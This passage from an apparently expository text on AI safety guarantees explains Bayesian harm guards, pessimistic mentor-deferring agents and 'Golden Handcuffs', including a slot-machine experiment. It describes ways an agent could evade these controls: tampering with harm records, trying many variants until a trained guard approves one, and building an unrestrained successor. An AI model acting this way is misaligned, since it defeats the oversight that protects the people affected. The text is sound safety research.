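Suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and the true theory has prior weight 0.01, so the denominator is $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. To certify that the chance of harm is at most 1%, the guard must check that every theory's posterior weight times its predicted harm is below $0.01 \times 0.0005 = 5 \times 10^{-6}$.

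This makes the guard extremely cautious. A theory that predicts certain harm blocks the action unless its posterior weight is below one in 200,000. If the guard gives the correct theory 90% of the posterior weight, the action can pass only if that theory puts the risk below about one in 180,000, although the company asked only for 1%. An action with a real risk of one in 100,000 would fail the check.

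The lower limit on the true theory's posterior can't be improved in general. Suppose the true theory starts with weight 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, while its only rival gives that observation probability 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the observation occurs, the true theory's weight falls to about 0.0005 and stays there.

The same fact can be used to get a tighter bound on harm. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(*)$, the true theory stays in the top set with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the highest harm predicted by any theory in that set is a valid bound. The table compares the two bounds for $\alpha$ just below 0.0005, when one rival theory predicts harm and the rest of the posterior belongs to a theory that predicts none.

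| Rival's posterior weight | Harm it predicts | Weak bound | Top-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | no limit | 100% |

With a 1% threshold, the weak bound blocks the action in all four cases, while the top-set bound blocks it only in the last. Both bounds hold at every step for all proposed actions simultaneously, so an agent gains nothing by searching for strange actions, provided the guard computes its posterior exactly and the true theory is in its class. This guarantee is much stronger than accuracy on most queries, which is all that LawZero assumes for a finitely trained predictor in its 2026 argument.

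Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does, so no division by $\delta P(*)$ is needed. But the result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent that learns and changes its behaviour doesn't produce independent observations.

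As with LawZero's guardrail, the small risks of separately certified actions can still add up.

An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when it is recorded. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. After successful tampering, the data favour the theory about records. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are probably still in the top set just before the first attempt. The guard can block that attempt if tampering is a harm under the theory about real harm.

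### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these guards on a gambling game with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features add to a lever's average reward. This gives 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's pursuit of higher rewards conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guard rejects every lever.

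The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guard and several rejection thresholds. For comparison, one guard used the prediction averaged over the posterior, and another knew the true theory.

The top-set guard's behaviour depended strongly on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the guard that used the average prediction, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. Since each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. The guard based on the result for independent data was similarly cautious, although the game did not satisfy that result's assumptions.

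Accurate predictions weren't enough to prevent explosions when the threshold was loose. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have about a 93% chance of causing at least one.

A separate check compared the top-set estimates with the real risks. The guard overestimated the risk more often than the theory guarantees. But for large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding, and its good overall record came from less dangerous levers. An agent that seeks high rewards would tend to choose the more dangerous levers.

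The agent in the game chose among the permitted levers by expected reward and didn't plan around the guard, so the game doesn't test an agent that tries to outwit it. Bengio and colleagues list the loopholes such an agent might exploit as an open problem. They also don't bound how many harmless actions a guard will block, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm where there is none. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

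### An agent that fears the unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier design in which a mentor of this kind is central and the agent restrains itself. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and selects from the top until the selected models together hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

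The agent also keeps a posterior over the mentor's policy. At each step it samples a world-model and a mentor-model, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random positive margin, or if that estimate is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Like Mentee, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

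The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, including one that nobody has thought to describe. Consider a model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, its weight stays at a constant fraction $c_E$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, this altered model stays among those the agent considers, so any action that triggers $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers. If the true model has prior weight $w$, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

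$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w}.$$

The proof uses the same kind of hypothesis as the theorem about the KL penalty, one that agrees with the data until something new happens. Such hypotheses can allow an agent constrained to stay close to a mixture to carry out an unusual plan, but they give a pessimistic agent a reason to avoid novelty.

If $c_E$ and $w$ are both $2^{-20}$, a failure probability of 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be about $9 \times 10^{-15}$. The agent must then take some extremely improbable models into account. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, much as starting with a series of queries might help the querying imitator.

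The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will act like its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, but heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer will eventually be 99% certain that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. If $\beta$ is high enough, the theorem implies only that the mentor probably makes the choice that pushes the observer's certainty past 99%.

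The same thing could happen with a harmful event. A sales agent might promise early delivery to forty clients, one at a time, until the factory cannot keep the rep's next ordinary promise. The theorem would still hold, because the rep would be the first to cause the breach.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution without searching for the worst case. Their agent's optimising policy maximises expected reward under the posterior mixture. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After long experience of acceptable rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

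Two conditions transfer control to a mentor:

- If the best achievable expected value is −1 or lower, a mentor takes the next step.
- With probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The first condition is for safety. The second lets the agent learn what the mentors know without exploring on its own.

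These random handovers are frequent for a long time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each lasts about 230 steps around step one million, and the average wait between them is about 100 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. That share falls to about 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. The expected number of safety handovers over the agent's whole life is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}$, which is about 1.4 million steps for $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 2^{-20}$.

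The performance guarantee compares the agent with the best mentor it consults often enough. For any fixed tolerance and every $\epsilon > 0$, the number of steps among the first $T$ at which the agent falls short of that mentor by more than the tolerance grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$. Cohen and Hutter had not proved a rate. As with Mentee, the comparison doesn't count damage the agent has already done.

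For safety, let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $E$, the optimising policy never triggers $E$ before a mentor has. The proof again uses environments that seem normal until $E$ happens, but these then pay $-L$ forever. Once $E$ happens, the posterior weight of such environments is at least about $2^{-K(E)}$, up to a constant factor. If they hold a share $p$, the agent's expected value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$, which is −1 or lower when $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 1{,}000$, a share of 0.2% is enough. The optimising policy acts only when its best action has a value above −1, so it can't choose an action that triggers $E$.

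This guarantee has no failure probability and doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment, both improvements on the 2020 result. It also still holds for a while after a mentor has triggered $E$. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required minimum, the optimising policy can't trigger $E$ until $E$ has happened 36 times. This restriction is useful if $E$ is a rare accident, but if $E$ is a harmless kind of refund, the mentors have to issue the first 36 themselves.

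The drawback is that $L$ grows exponentially with the complexity of the event. With $L = 1{,}000$, the guarantee covers only events that take fewer than ten bits to describe, even if $C$ is zero. The performance bound grows like $L^2$. For a single mentor, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 2^{-20}$, the bound on the total squared shortfall becomes informative only after about $2 \times 10^{23}$ steps. Covering events one bit more complex doubles $L$ and makes that wait about 64 times longer. The agent may learn much faster than the bound implies, but nobody has tested it, and its exact form isn't computable.

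Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything that requires superhuman skill. A mentor also inherits whatever situation the agent has created, which is the problem in the delivery example. And the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop that successor.

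### What each restraint costs

The table gives the "mightn't" version of the KL constraint, because the version that uses a plain mixture has no comparable guarantee.

| | KL limit with minima | Harm guard | Golden Handcuffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class must contain | the demonstrator's policy | the true theory | the true environment |
| People must supply | a limit on the divergence and a value for $\alpha$ | a definition of harm and a value for $\alpha$ | safe mentors and a value for $L$ |
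| What the theorem limits | divergence from the demonstrator | the chance of harm from each action | first occurrences of simple events |
| Chance that the guarantee fails | at most $\alpha/w$ | at most $\delta$ | none |
| Price in caution | performance stays close to the demonstrator's | the guard may block almost everything | the agent avoids harmless novelty too |
| Calls for help | whenever the agent declines to act | none, but the agent may have to stop | frequent at first, then rarer |

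The guard gives the most direct protection to a company that can describe the harm it fears, but it may reject nearly every useful action. Golden Handcuffs requires only an upper limit on how complex that description would be, not the description itself. But it depends on mentors who never cause the harm themselves, even from a position the agent has put them in. The KL limit depends on a demonstrator who would never cause the harm, and gives weak protection if she occasionally might.

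All three guarantees use exact posterior weights, and replacing them with a trained network matters more here than in ordinary prediction. Suppose the network wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 10,000, and its errors are independent. It will almost certainly block a single harmful proposal, but if the agent tries 50,000 variants and uses any that the network approves, at least one gets through with probability 99.3%.
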